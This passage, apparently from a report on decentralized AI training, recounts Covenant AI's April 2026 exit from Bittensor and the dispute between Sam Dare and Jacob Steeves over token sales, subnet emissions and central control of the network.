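Covenant AI, the company that ran Templar and two other subnets, left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, shortly after finishing the 72-billion-parameter model. In a statement quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, who also co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, of controlling the network. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's subnets, restricted the team's control of its discussion channels, withdrawn support for its infrastructure and sold tokens to pressure the company.

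The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves replied the next day. "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," Steeves wrote, adding that the sales came to less than 1% of what Steeves had invested in Dare's teams. Steeves explained the sales by saying that the three subnets were not running and were burning nearly all of their miners' rewards. Steeves also admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, but did not respond to the wider claim about control of the network.

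According to both accounts, Steeves sold tokens, and he acknowledged that this affected payments to the subnets as any other sale would. Under the rules at the time, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on how much TAO investors were moving into or out of its token. A large investor with no special powers could therefore reduce the rewards that supported miners' pay by selling, even if the miners had done nothing differently. The price of TAO fell by 15% within two hours of Dare's announcement, which also reduced the value of rewards that miners had earned but not yet sold.

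The dispute gives little direct evidence about individual rationality for miners. Covenant AI was a subnet owner, and Dare cited governance rather than unprofitable work as the reason for leaving. Neither side published what miners had earned or spent.

Six weeks later, Steeves announced that the network would block payments to some subnets from 26 May. The targets, listed in TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week*, included subnets that had long burned all of their miners' rewards and had no plan to resume paying them. The announcement does not show that Steeves could have blocked payments in April, but by July, Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled* described a switch that only the network's central administrators can operate. When they switch off a subnet, its miners still receive the subnet's token, but no new TAO enters the pool where the miners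 would sell it.
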